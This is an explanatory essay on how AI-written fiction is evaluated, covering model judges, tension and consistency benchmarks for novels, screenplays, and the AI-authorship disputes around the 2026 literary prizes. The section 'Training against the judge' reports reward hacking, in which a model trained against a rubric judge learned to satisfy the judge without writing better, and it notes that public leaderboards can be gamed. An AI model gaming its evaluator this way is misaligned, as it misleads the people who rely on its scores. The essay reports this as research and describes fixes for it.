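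In a smaller test, reported in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, a model judge and a human reader agreed on overall quality for only 40% of 30 pairs of stories. They agreed on which story followed its instructions better for 63%. Ties were possible, so guessing would produce agreement less than 50% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because the test used only 30 pairs, each with one human reader.

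Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard run by Surge AI, uses screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals as judges instead of language models. Surge argues that casual readers making quick checks reward impressive-looking prose and miss continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge sells human evaluation, so it benefits if customers think expert judges are necessary.

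### *New Yorker* stories under a model's rubric

Sui and colleagues applied EQ-Bench's rubric to published human fiction. *New Yorker* stories scored 78.6, while the leading models' stories, each a single unrevised attempt, scored 81 to 84.

The researchers argue that none of the rubric's 22 criteria directly covers narrative tension, and they built a measure of it called 100-Endings. A language model reads a story up to a given sentence and writes 100 guesses at how it will end. A second model checks each guess against the rest of the story. The procedure repeats sentence by sentence from 10% to 99% of the way through, and the score is the average share of guesses that are wrong. A high score means the ending stays hard to predict.

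| Stories | EQ-Bench rubric | Failed guesses, whole story | Failed guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 81–84 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| *New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateur, selected | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur, unselected | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |

The *New Yorker* stories rank first on this measure and the models rank last, behind even unselected amateurs. The gap is widest near the end of the stories, by which point most of the models' endings have become obvious.

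It seems more likely that the rubric is missing something than that these models had overtaken the magazine's writers. In Chakrabarty's 2023 test, experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time, although the models it was compared with were much weaker. The rubric may also have put the magazine's writers at a disadvantage, because it gives credit for following a prompt and they were not writing to one.

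But 100-Endings is not yet a proven alternative. Sui and colleagues treat its ranking as evidence that it works because it puts the *New Yorker* first, as they already believed it should. Incoherent stories are also hard to predict, so unpredictability doesn't always indicate tension. AI stories may be predictable to the model making the guesses partly because language models share plotting habits, as *StoryScope* found, and a human reader might be less sure of the ending. When five experts rated tension in six stories, their average ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66. With so few stories, a correlation that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. All six were AI stories, so the check doesn't test the comparison with human fiction.

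### An alpha of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.44

In the September 2026 paper on incremental instructions, three people rated 100 stories for originality from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.036, close to what chance would produce. That looks incompatible with another result in the paper, a correlation of 0.437 between the model judge's originality scores and the average of the three human ratings.

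This is partly because averaging across readers cancels some of their individual reactions, as it did for the panel of poets. The model judge is compared only with the average, so it can match that average more closely than one reader matches another.

However, averaging doesn't fully explain the reported correlation of 0.437. Putting 0.036 into the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.10 for the average of three readers. Even a perfect judge's scores can't be expected to correlate with that average at more than the square root of its reliability, which is 0.32.

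The remaining gap probably arises because alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement. Suppose one reader gives two stories a 1 and a 2, and another gives the same stories a 4 and a 5. They agree on which story is better, but alpha is −0.35 because it compares the scores themselves. Correlation ignores differences in severity if every reader has rated every story, as they did here. The human readers may therefore have agreed more about the order of the stories than 0.036 suggests. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.27 to 0.58 and includes 0.32.

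A model judge can detect a faint shared preference among readers who mostly disagree. This makes it somewhat useful for comparing large groups of stories, but nearly useless for predicting whether a particular reader will find a particular story original. Even group comparisons can be wrong. The study tested whether models write better when they receive all their instructions at once or a few at a time. The model judge rated the stories slightly more original when the instructions came a few at a time. Human ratings leaned the other way on average, though not quite clearly enough to rule out chance.

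### Length, ornament and the judge's own prose

Model judges make some systematic errors, and one of the best known is favoring longer text. In the Reddit data, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a reward model trained without a correction for this learned to choose the longer story in most cases. Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs by length to prevent this. EQ-Bench instead cuts each piece to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, which removes the advantage of length but also cuts off the ending of any longer story.

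Judges also reward ornate prose. OpenAI's models, for example, gave high marks to Heilig's pseudo-literary nonsense. In EQ-Bench's comparisons, the judge is instructed to mark down "flowery verbosity" and "gratuitous metaphor", but this works only if the judge can recognise overwriting.

The order in which the stories are presented also affects the judge's preference. In the September study, swapping the two stories changed the judge's preference on quality in about one pair in six. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results mostly removes this effect, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

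Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to correct. EQ-Bench does not adjust for it, although its judge is a Claude model and it ranks other Claude models. GPT-5.2 still scored slightly higher on the rubric than the two Claude models Sui and colleagues list, so any bias was not strong enough to put Claude first.

It is hard to tell a model's bias toward its own stories from good judgment, because a model that writes the best stories should give them high marks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that subjective tasks can't separate the two explanations, since either preference is defensible, so they used tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond the Surface*, by a different team (Chen, Wang and colleagues), uses trusted "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality and counts as bias only the amount by which a model's scores for its own work exceed them.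 For fiction, those gold judgments would have to come from readers, and model judges were supposed to avoid the cost of using readers.

Judges that see one story or one pair at a time also miss similarities across a model's stories. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that existing benchmarks consider each output in isolation, so they don't penalize a model for writing much the same thing every time. EQ-Bench reports a separate figure for repeated words and phrases, but a model could do well on that measure even if it told the same story 96 times in different words.

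### The case for model judges

The most obvious argument for model judges is that they save time and money. The 96 pieces in an EQ-Bench run can total 67,000 words even after cutting. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about four and a half hours to read them, before comparing any with other models' work. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that human grading is too expensive and slow for a field with new models nearly every week, and too hard to repeat at scale. They still collect human judgments to check each model judge, and they leave out tasks for which no judge agrees well enough with people. This seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody repeats the check as models' writing changes.

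A judge can also be wrong about many individual stories and still rank models correctly. Suppose one model writes the better story on every one of 96 prompts, and the judge picks that story only 60% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the better model has about a 97% chance of winning most of the comparisons. This is the strongest reason not to dismiss leaderboards because of the modest accuracies above, but it applies only when the errors are random. If the judge picks the more ornate story 60% of the time, then by the same arithmetic the model with the more ornate prose is almost certain to win.

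Consistent scoring has limited value in a judge. *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, a test of judges that EQ-Bench published in 2024. Half of a judge's score came from correlations, and the other half from how widely it spread the models' scores and how cleanly it separated one model from another. A judge that strongly and consistently preferred bad metaphors could do well on the second half.

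Model judges are easier to rerun than human panels. A researcher can have the same judge compare stories from 2023 and 2026, whereas a human panel's members or tastes would have changed. This depends on the judge staying the same. Sui and colleagues found that when EQ-Bench replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge, it updated the rubric scores but not most of the Elo ratings, so the ratings mixed the preferences of two judges. A downloadable model would be safer for a long-running series, since its owner can't withdraw it.

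### Training against the judge

A judge that works tolerably well for measuring models can fail when a developer uses it to train one. Motwani and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, a judge scored them against a fixed rubric, and training made the model more likely to write the kinds of story that scored well. The judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but when an outside judge, GPT-5.2, compared the stories with the untrained model's, their win rate did not consistently improve. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model learns what the judge rewards instead of learning to write better.

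To fix this, the researchers have a frozen copy of the original model compare each story with the others written for the same prompt, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion. Every 100 steps they add another, which receives half the total weight while the older ones share the rest. The model therefore has less time to exploit any single criterion. The win rate levelled off at roughly 55% to 65% with the fixed rubric, but with the changing criteria it kept rising for more than 1,000 steps and reached about 75%.

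Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is evidence that models can improve at fiction without a checkable answer or a judge stronger than the model itself. The researchers' explanation is that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. However, the stories used for comparison were a small model's first attempts. The human check was also essential, because the judge's scores had looked just as encouraging when the training failed.

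Leaderboards are exposed to the same problem, because EQ-Bench's prompts and code are public and its judge is a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. Sui and colleagues built a system that first plans a story's twists and what information to withhold, then writes the story. It got the top score on EQ-Bench, but on their own measure of tension it closed only about half the gap between AI stories and *New Yorker* stories.

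## Tests of whole novels and screenplays

The judges on creative writing leaderboards read a page or two at a time. Researchers who test longer work have mostly started by checking whether a story contradicts itself, the part of the evaluation that has right answers.

### Counting contradictions

ConStory-Bench, the benchmark from *Lost in Stories*, uses a checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini to look for 19 kinds of error, including wrong dates, changes in a character's appearance, forgotten abilities and abandoned plot lines. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, so an 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2.5. But the released code counts each kind of error only once per story, so five wrong dates raise the score no more than one would.

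Dividing by length matters because some models write much more than others. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about 1,200 words long and GPT-5's about 9,000. That gave GPT-4o 0.711 errors per 10,000 words and GPT-5 0.113. If GPT-5 kept up that rate for a 90,000-word novel, the checker would report about one error.

Many contradictions appear a long way from the fact they contradict. For geographical errors, the average distance was 31% of the story, or about 93 pages in a 300-page novel. For slips in point of view, the distance was usually less than 5%.

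To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 171, about a third as many, but they were paid a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days, which left little time for careful reading.

The checker also can't distinguish a mistake from an inconsistency the writer intended. If the narrator of a murder mystery turns out to have lied about where she was on the night of the murder, the book may lose marks for a twist that makes it better.

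### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* extended the count to the length of a novel. It compared two ways for a model to keep track of a book while writing it chapter by chapter from a fixed outline. In the first, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far after each chapter. In the second, a system called NSTAgent, the model keeps separate records of characters, past events and unresolved setups, such as a planted clue, and can look things up in earlier chapters.

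DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each wrote stories of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 words from 100 prompts, and stories of 100,000 words from 50 of those prompts. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was given the whole book but reported a contradiction only if the later of the two passages fell in roughly the last 10,000 words. This let it catch conflicts with chapter one while checking a similar amount of text at every length. The researchers had first tried listing the errors in entire books, but the count rose only from 3.7 at 20,000 words to 9.3 at 100,000.

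The table gives the contradictions reported per 10,000 words, this time counting every instance.

| Writing model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

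Error density rose between 10,000 and 20,000 words and changed much less after that. If the endings are typical of the whole books, the total number of errors grows roughly in proportion to length, without a sharp increase as the stories approach the length of a novel. The choice of memory mattered more in long books than in short ones, at least for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Summaries introduced an error into one of the 100,000-word stories, in which a videotape harms anyone born after 1990 and the characters' birth dates therefore matter to the plot. In the version written from summaries, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary gives "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book her date of birth is 6 February 1963. NSTAgent's records prevent much of this drift, but they also preserve mistakes. In a shorter horror story, the model renamed Bishop Armitage as Bishop Haldane, recorded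 the new name and used it from then on.

A list of unkept promises helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about two plot threads in each of its longest books, whichever memory it used.

The researchers also tested their judge by planting contradictions. It caught 119 of 120, including pairs of statements about 100,000 words apart. But the contradictions were blatant, and the judge raised false alarms of the same type in six of 24 control passages. It typically recorded each planted contradiction as about four kinds of error, so the figures in the table overstate the number of separate mistakes. They are more useful for comparing the two memories than for estimating how many errors a book contains.

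### Consistent and dull

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged the quality of the writing. It wrote five criteria for each prompt, then scored the story from 1 to 10 on each. One prompt asked for a story told entirely in dialogue, and one criterion for it was whether the story contained any narration or speaker tags. Criteria like that mostly reward following the prompt.

Average quality scores stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 at every length, for both models and both kinds of memory. The 100,000-word books may have been as good as the short stories, or the judge may not have lowered its scores for tedium. The study had no human readers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could write a 100,000-word book for about $1.32, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to finish it.

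A book can be consistent and still be one that nobody would want to finish. Suppose a woman catalogues a dead man's library, one shelf per chapter, for 40 chapters. The dates are right, the weather suits the season and her cup is always blue. In the last chapter she finishes the bottom shelf and goes home. A checker would find no contradictions or abandoned plot threads, but the book has no plot threads at all. A better novelist might have her find a note in her own handwriting, though she had never been in the house before she took the job. Readers would want to know how the note got there, but the checker might report it as an error.

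A novel can also be good despite real errors. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and later reappears, both times without explanation.

### Fifteen stories read in full

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) had people read long AI-written stories from beginning to end. The paper introduced NarraWorld, a memory system that records what each character believes as well as what is true. If Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it while he is out, the system still records that Leo believes the key is in the drawer, so the next chapter can have him look there.

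The human test used five story openings. GPT-5 continued each one for 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words, once with NarraWorld, once with a rival memory system and once with the full text so far. Two assessors with a background in narrative analysis read each of the 15 stories without knowing which system had produced it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the stories separately.

| Quality | Correlation between model and human scores |
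|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 0.68 |
| World and coherence | 0.61 |
| Character | 0.52 |
| Plot | 0.48 |
| Style and creativity | 0.38 |
| Overall | 0.55 |

The judge did best on the qualities that are easiest to check and worst on style. This fits the tests of shorter fiction, but 15 stories are too few to establish it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.83, and the one for style includes zero. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the stories as independent when each opening produced three of them.

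The human readers didn't agree closely on style either. Their scores differed from each other's by an average of nine points out of 100, and from the judge's by 7.6. But small differences can still reorder a ranking when most of the stories have similar scores. The judge's scores were also higher than the readers', by nearly six points overall.

The human readers' scores offer some evidence that a system can do better than others on consistency but worse on style. Stories written with the full text available got the highest score for world and coherence, 88, and the lowest for style and creativity, 72. NarraWorld's stories scored 86 and 82. With only five stories per system, this evidence is suggestive at best.

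The assessors also looked for contradictions in 36 shorter stories written from ConStory-Bench prompts and settled on five errors. The automatic checker reported eight, four of which matched theirs. Some of the other four may have been real errors that the assessors missed, since the web novelists overlooked most of the planted errors.

The density also means little outside its own study. On open-ended prompts, NarraWorld's stories had 0.12 kinds of error per 10,000 words, while GPT-5.6 Luna's 10,000-word stories with NSTAgent had 4.9. Both studies used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The writing models differed, but a newer GPT model is unlikely to be 40 times worse at staying consistent. The judge's instructions probably explain much of the gap. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, changing how the story was marked up for the judge nearly tripled the alerts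 on the same stories.

### A lead in first chapters

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), of the company Pageshift Entertainment, claim in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* that their model, with only 14 billion parameters, writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had other models summarise about 6,000 public-domain books scene by scene, then chapter by chapter, then each book as a whole. They trained their own model to work in the opposite direction, from a reader's request to a plan for the book, then to plans for its chapters and finally to the original text.

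Zierstek and colleagues think language models can't reliably tell good writing from bad, so they drew seven narrower tests from narrative theory instead of asking a model for an overall verdict. One is whether a character responds when something blocks a goal, and another is whether the opening mystery stays unresolved. A language model extracts the relevant information from the text, and fixed rules determine whether the text passes.

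On 360 prompts, the company's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on four, while Claude did better on the other three, which were keeping a character's goal active, making the initial situation clear and controlling the viewpoint. The company's model kept the mystery open in 32.2% of cases, compared with less than 8% for each of its rivals. This fits the company's explanation that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it too quick to explain things.

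All seven comparisons used first chapters only. Leaving a mystery open is usually good in a first chapter, but a book that never resolved it would pass the test just as easily. The company also designed the tests itself, and a chapter can pass them without pleasing a reader.

Its results are much worse for later chapters. A score for how closely each chapter followed its plan fell from 73% in the first chapter to 65% in the second and 51% in the last one evaluated. Novelists often abandon their outlines for good reasons, so this score doesn't directly measure quality. But the researchers call the result insufficient for reliable book-length writing, and they found that very long runs eventually fall into an "unrecoverable repetition spiral". The evidence supports a lead over GPT-5.5 only in some features of an opening chapter, which is much less than the paper's title suggests.

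### Reading part of a book for the whole

Testing first chapters is fairly reasonable, because a bad opening is a good reason to stop reading. Literary agents often ask for sample chapters for the same reason. But an opening mostly sets up expectations for the rest of the book, and a judge who reads only the opening can't tell whether the author meets them.

Scoring every chapter separately covers the whole text but can miss contradictions between chapters. One fantasy novel from the NSTAgent experiments has a prophecy stone that sings when the hero meets another of the chosen. In the version written from summaries, it sings in two early chapters. In a later chapter, it sings "for the first time since the Ember-Scar". Someone who read only that chapter might find the moment stirring, without knowing that it had already happened twice.

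A judge who sees one chapter at a time also misses repetition that irritates someone reading the whole book. The automatic scores in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* may not reflect this repetition, because they average 14 separate chapter scores with one score for the whole story. The whole-story score counts for only a fifteenth of the total, and the judge bases it on a summary.

Summaries preserve a story's events but lose much of how it is told. Zierstek and colleagues point out that pacing and the amount of exposition tend to disappear, so their system scores each scene for such things separately. A summary can also hide a contradiction by accident. In the prophecy novel, the summary changed the stone's earlier singing to pulsing and humming, so a judge who read the summary and the later chapter would have missed the contradiction in the book.

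Giving a model the full text avoids these problems if the model can use it. In an early trial for the NSTAgent study, a weaker judge found 93% of planted contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 to 100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not have this difficulty with obvious contradictions. Finding a fact from 300 pages earlier is easier than judging whether an ending was worth the wait. None of these studies tested whether a model notices when a long book becomes tedious.

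Human readers can notice contradictions if they read the whole book, but they forget details. This makes them poor proofreaders but may make them better judges of pay-off, since an ending has to work for people who remember the book imperfectly. It would make sense to have a program check for contradictions and people judge the rest, though having people read whole books is expensive.

### Scripts and the people who read them

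There is less evidence about screenplays than about novels. DeepMind's Dramatron, an early system, turned a one-sentence premise into a title, characters, a plot outline, locations and dialogue. In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2023), 15 theatre and film professionals wrote with it. They found it useful for ideas and world-building, but complained that its logic had gaps and its dialogue lacked subtext.

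Those complaints are about a 2022 model, and later models write much better dialogue. But according to the 2026 Fabula paper, writers mainly want to find their own voice, and better dialogue alone doesn't give them that. A screenwriter may have no use for a polished scene they would never have written, but may get a good idea from a clumsy one. Studies of writing tools are therefore better evidence of whether a model helps a writer than of whether it could write a good screenplay on its own.

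Film companies pay readers to judge scripts by writing "coverage", a short report that summarises the script and usually ends in a verdict of pass, consider or recommend. Researchers have studied agreement among these readers far less than agreement among the referees of scientific journals. In the 2026 skill-training study, only one professional screenwriter compared the short-drama scripts, so the study can't show whether another would have made the same choices.

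Script readers reject most of what they read, so two of them would usually give the same verdict by chance. If each recommends one script in 20, and they agree beyond chance only as much as journal referees do, then when one recommends a script, the other has about a one-in-five chance of recommending it too. A single reader's verdict on an AI script, favorable or not, would therefore be weak evidence.

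A script is also a plan for a film, so a reader has to imagine how it will play on screen. "They fight" takes a second to read but could fill ten minutes of screen time. "I'm fine" can be dull on the page but become the best moment in the film, depending on who says it and what the camera shows. Other lines, such as "she remembers her mother's kitchen", read well but give the camera nothing to film. A model trained to please script readers might learn to write more lines like that.

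A production shows reviewers things they can't see on the page, but it also reflects other people's work. Reviewers saw staged versions of scripts written with Dramatron, and when an audience laughs at such a play, the reason may be the actor rather than the script. To separate the script from the performance, a producer would have to stage an AI script and a human one with the same director, cast and budget.

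## Literary prizes as unplanned blind tests

Researchers can rarely afford to have people read whole books, but prize juries read them every year. If the entries are anonymous, a prize is also a blind test in which experts compare many works. Some of those works now involve AI, so the results give some evidence of how good such writing can be. But prizes aren't designed to test AI, and the organisers usually don't know which entries a model helped to write.

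### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter and takes unpublished stories from across the Commonwealth, a group of mostly former British territories. It pays £2,500 to each of five regional winners and £5,000 to the overall winner. In 2026, readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five (The Free Press, 2026). An entry picked at random had about one chance in 1,560 of winning its region.

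One regional winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", a 3,385-word story by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. It follows a poor farmer who plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the Caribbean judge, Sharma Taylor, called the language "sublime" and admired its "voice of restraint and quiet authority".

The Foundation, which runs the prize, announced the regional winners on 13 May. Five days later the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted that ChatGPT had written Nazir's story, pointing to its many sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z". Another user ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged all of it as AI-generated. Pangram (2026), the company behind the detector, then tested the regional winners back to 2012 and flagged three of the five from 2026 and one from 2025. Longreads (2026),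 quoting Vauhini Vara's report in *The Atlantic*, gives the 2026 figures as 100% for the stories by Nazir and John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, and 89% for one by Sharon Aruparayil of India.

Pangram splits a text into segments and reports the percentage that it classifies as AI-generated. A score of 100% means that it flagged every segment, not that the text is certain to be AI-generated.

All three writers denied the accusations. Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts using speech-to-text software on his phone, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*.

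The Foundation chose not to use AI detectors. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, explained in May that giving them unpublished stories would raise problems of consent, and that they make mistakes. The Foundation instead asked all five regional winners how they had worked, and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later, Nazir won the overall prize. Louise Doughty, the novelist who chaired the judges, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving".

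The literary magazine *Granta* had published the regional winners online for more than ten years but had no say in choosing them. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), disclosed in May that the magazine had asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but added that a few passages didn't fit that pattern. This is weak evidence, because nobody has established how often a general chatbot gets such questions right, and Rausing said the answer might reflect AI bias. *Granta* later withdrew from the prize, and its board ended all external publishing partnerships "for the sake of our own editorial integrity", according to a statement quoted by Scroll.

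### What the judges' choice could show

If the accusations are correct, prose written at least partly by a model got past the seven or more people who the Foundation says read each winning story. Pangram flagged three stories written by people if the Foundation is right. Neither outcome would mean the judges failed, because their job was to find the best stories. An AI-written winner would be evidence that experienced readers can admire such writing when they don't know its source.

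Other writers thought the judges had chosen badly. In Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, says that none of the metaphors serve the characters or the narrative. The Booker Prize winner Marlon James mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". These critics had the advantage of looking closely at one story, while the judges had to choose among many. But the critics also knew about the accusations, and readers in the Villanova study rated AI stories lower once they learned that AI had written them.

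Global Voices also quotes the critic Lina Abushouk, who offered a less personal explanation. She argued that the formula for "authentic" postcolonial fiction, with its dense atmosphere, labour and poverty, is now so fixed that a language model can reproduce it convincingly. If she is right, a story that follows the formula could win regardless of who or what wrote it, and the win would show more about prize juries' taste than about the writer's skill.

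The result is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 7,806 entrants used AI. If 60% did, chance would produce three AI-assisted winners out of five on average. If 2% did, three such winners would suggest either that AI gave those writers a large advantage or that the detector was wrong.

### How far to trust a detector

Detectors can wrongly flag human writing or miss AI writing. How often they miss AI writing depends on how it was generated. In Chakrabarty's 2025 experiment, Pangram caught nearly all the passages from prompted models but missed 97% of those from fine-tuned models, so a clean result doesn't rule out the use of a fine-tuned model.

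False alarms matter more to an accused writer than missed AI text does. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Pangram claims to detect AI writing with 99% accuracy, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The prize's archive provides a rough check on false alarms. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote the roughly 55 stories that won regional prizes from 2012 to 2022. Jenna Russell, a doctoral student working at Pangram as an intern, found no story before 2025 that appeared to be AI-written. Zero false alarms in about 55 stories is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. It could be higher for new stories if Pangram's training data included some of the old winners, which have been online for years.

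Even a false-positive rate of 1% would cause trouble for an organiser who screened every entry. Suppose that 1% of the 7,806 Commonwealth entries were AI-written and the detector caught them all. It would correctly flag 78 stories and wrongly flag 77, so about half of the accused writers would be innocent. If 10% of the entries were AI-written, it would correctly flag 781 and wrongly flag 70, so only about one accused writer in 12 would be innocent. The strength of a flag as evidence therefore depends on how common AI use is, which the organiser doesn't know.

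Random false alarms probably don't explain all three flags in 2026. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human stories, and each error were independent, it would flag three or more of five human winners only about 0.1% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. Judges who like polished, aphoristic prose will tend to choose several such stories, and a detector that mistakes that style for a chatbot's would flag them together. The calculation also can't show which of the three writers, if any, used AI.

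Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English, citing Stanford University. Researchers there tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. That error rate is very high, but it comes from older programs and student essays. Pangram classified more than a decade of Commonwealth winners from the same five regions as human-written, which counts against a simple bias against Caribbean or Indian English.

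Nazir's own objection, that detectors produce false positives on "highly polished human prose", is harder to test. James O'Sullivan, who has written about computer analysis of literary style, made a related point in comments quoted by Global Voices. He saw several traits of language-model prose in the story but warned that public accusations would harm people whose style resembles a model's. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also pick up its habits, and a test on stories from before 2022 can't detect that.

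The most serious limit of detectors for measuring progress is that they analyze only the finished text. They can't show whether a model invented the plot or rewrote the sentences of a story that a person had finished. Drafts and time-stamped files are more useful because they record how the writing developed, although a writer could also save successive drafts of a model's text.

The two kinds of evidence conflicted again over the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of prizes given to works with known or suspected AI use, cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story. The story's author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's experiences. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reported in November that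 a review had found "no evidence" of generative AI use.

### A novel on the Goncourt list

The most prominent case at novel length is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (Bock, 2026) describes it as the literary discovery of the autumn season in France, with good press, strong sales and prizes. It won the bookshop chain Fnac's prize for novels. The Académie Goncourt then put it on the first list of 16 novels for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award.

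An anonymous account on X accused Orélien of writing the book almost entirely with AI, and a Pangram analysis supported the accusation. Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain. Orélien denied the accusation. RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) reported on 25 September that the Académie had removed the novel from its list. In a statement quoted by Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), the Académie judged the book to be "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence".

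The Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, later defended the decision in an interview reported in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that the results converged whichever detector was used. He also cited revelations of plagiarism. Agreement between detectors is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because developers may train them on similar collections of human and AI text, in which case they will share some mistakes.

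Evidence about the writing process came later, on 21 October, when the novel's Quebec publisher, Boréal, announced that AI had been used in writing it and ended its relationship with Orélien. Fabris (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, reports that Boréal based this on traces in the metadata of the novel's files, the information that software stores about a document alongside its text. Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI had been used. Orélien maintained his denial the next day, saying "The book was written by me" (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

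Boréal couldn't establish how much a model contributed to the novel, and the case's value as evidence about AI depends on that. If a model drafted most of the novel, then AI-written prose held the attention of juries and many buyers for an entire book, which none of the experiments on long fiction has come close to showing. If a model only corrected some sentences, the novel's success is irrelevant to whether models can write one. Sales figures, which forecasters sometimes propose as a test for AI-written books, wouldn't show which of these happened. The juries also knew whose name was on the cover, so this test was less blind than the Commonwealth prize.

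A less prestigious Japanese award provides clearer evidence about a long work, because the winning author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. In 2025 the web novel *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. AlphaPolis cancelled the planned print edition and manga adaptation and changed its rules, according to Yu's list. Popular web fantasy follows strong conventions, so the result may not carry over to literary fiction.

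### Declared use at the Hoshi award

The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize for short stories, allows AI and has entrants declare it. Its AI-assisted winners can therefore be compared with the number of AI-assisted entries, a figure the Commonwealth prize lacked. In 2026 the organisers received 2,107 entries and counted 491 of them, or 23.3%, as partly created with AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

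To see how surprising that is, suppose that AI use made no difference and the judges in effect drew four winners at random. The chance that a given winner had used AI is then *p* = 491/2,107, or 0.233. Exactly three AI-assisted winners can occur in four ways, because any one of the four could be the exception, and all four can occur in only one way:

P(three or more) = 4 · *p*³ · (1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.039 + 0.003 = 0.042

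So chance alone would produce three or more AI-assisted winners about 4% of the time. That is just below the 5% threshold many researchers use, so someone could present it as evidence that AI now helps people write prize-winning stories.

The first difficulty is that the three winners were in the award's general division, but Yu gives the 491 and the 2,107 only as totals for all divisions. If entrants in other divisions used AI less, the share in the general division was higher than 23%, and the result is less surprising.

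| Share of general-division entries that used AI | Chance of three or more AI-assisted winners |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1% |
| 23% | 4% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |

A second difficulty is what counted as using AI. The top prize went to *Genome Tower* by Shamizui, whose declared use was apparently limited to having a model name a fictional disease. En Shijima, who won another of the prizes, described working with AI as more like "choosing" than "writing". Rino Takinouchi had ChatGPT produce the initial material for *Erinnerung*, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added material about the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9.

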